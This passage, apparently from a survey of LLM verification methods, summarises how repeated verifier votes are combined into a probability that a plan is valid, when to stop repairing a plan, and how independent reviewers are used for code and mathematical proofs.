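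In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) have a verifier vote several times on each plan and use a formula to turn the votes into a probability that the plan is valid. The record is a set of numbers that the verifier never reads. With the error rates in the table above and even starting odds, two rejections followed by one approval of an unchanged step would leave only a 6% chance that the step is valid, so a single late approval would not be enough to accept it.

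The formula can also be used to decide when to stop revising. If a repair fixes 30% of invalid plans and ruins 10% of valid ones, another repair helps only if the plan has a less than 75% chance of being valid. On a deliberately difficult version of GSM8K, the share of valid plans was 60.6 percentage points higher with this approach than with five compulsory rounds of repair. The experiment tested early stopping and didn't compare hidden verdicts with visible ones. The calculation also assumes that repeated votes are independent, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

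*Adversarial Review* (2026) runs several code reviewers in parallel without letting them see each other's work, then leaves the decision to another model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) collects independent reviews of mathematical proofs and treats one concrete fatal defect as enough to reject a proof, whatever the other reviews conclude. This rule suits errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm. For ordinary review, the closest test is Song's comparison of second reviewers, in which a fresh reader found a few more real errors but added many more false alarms.
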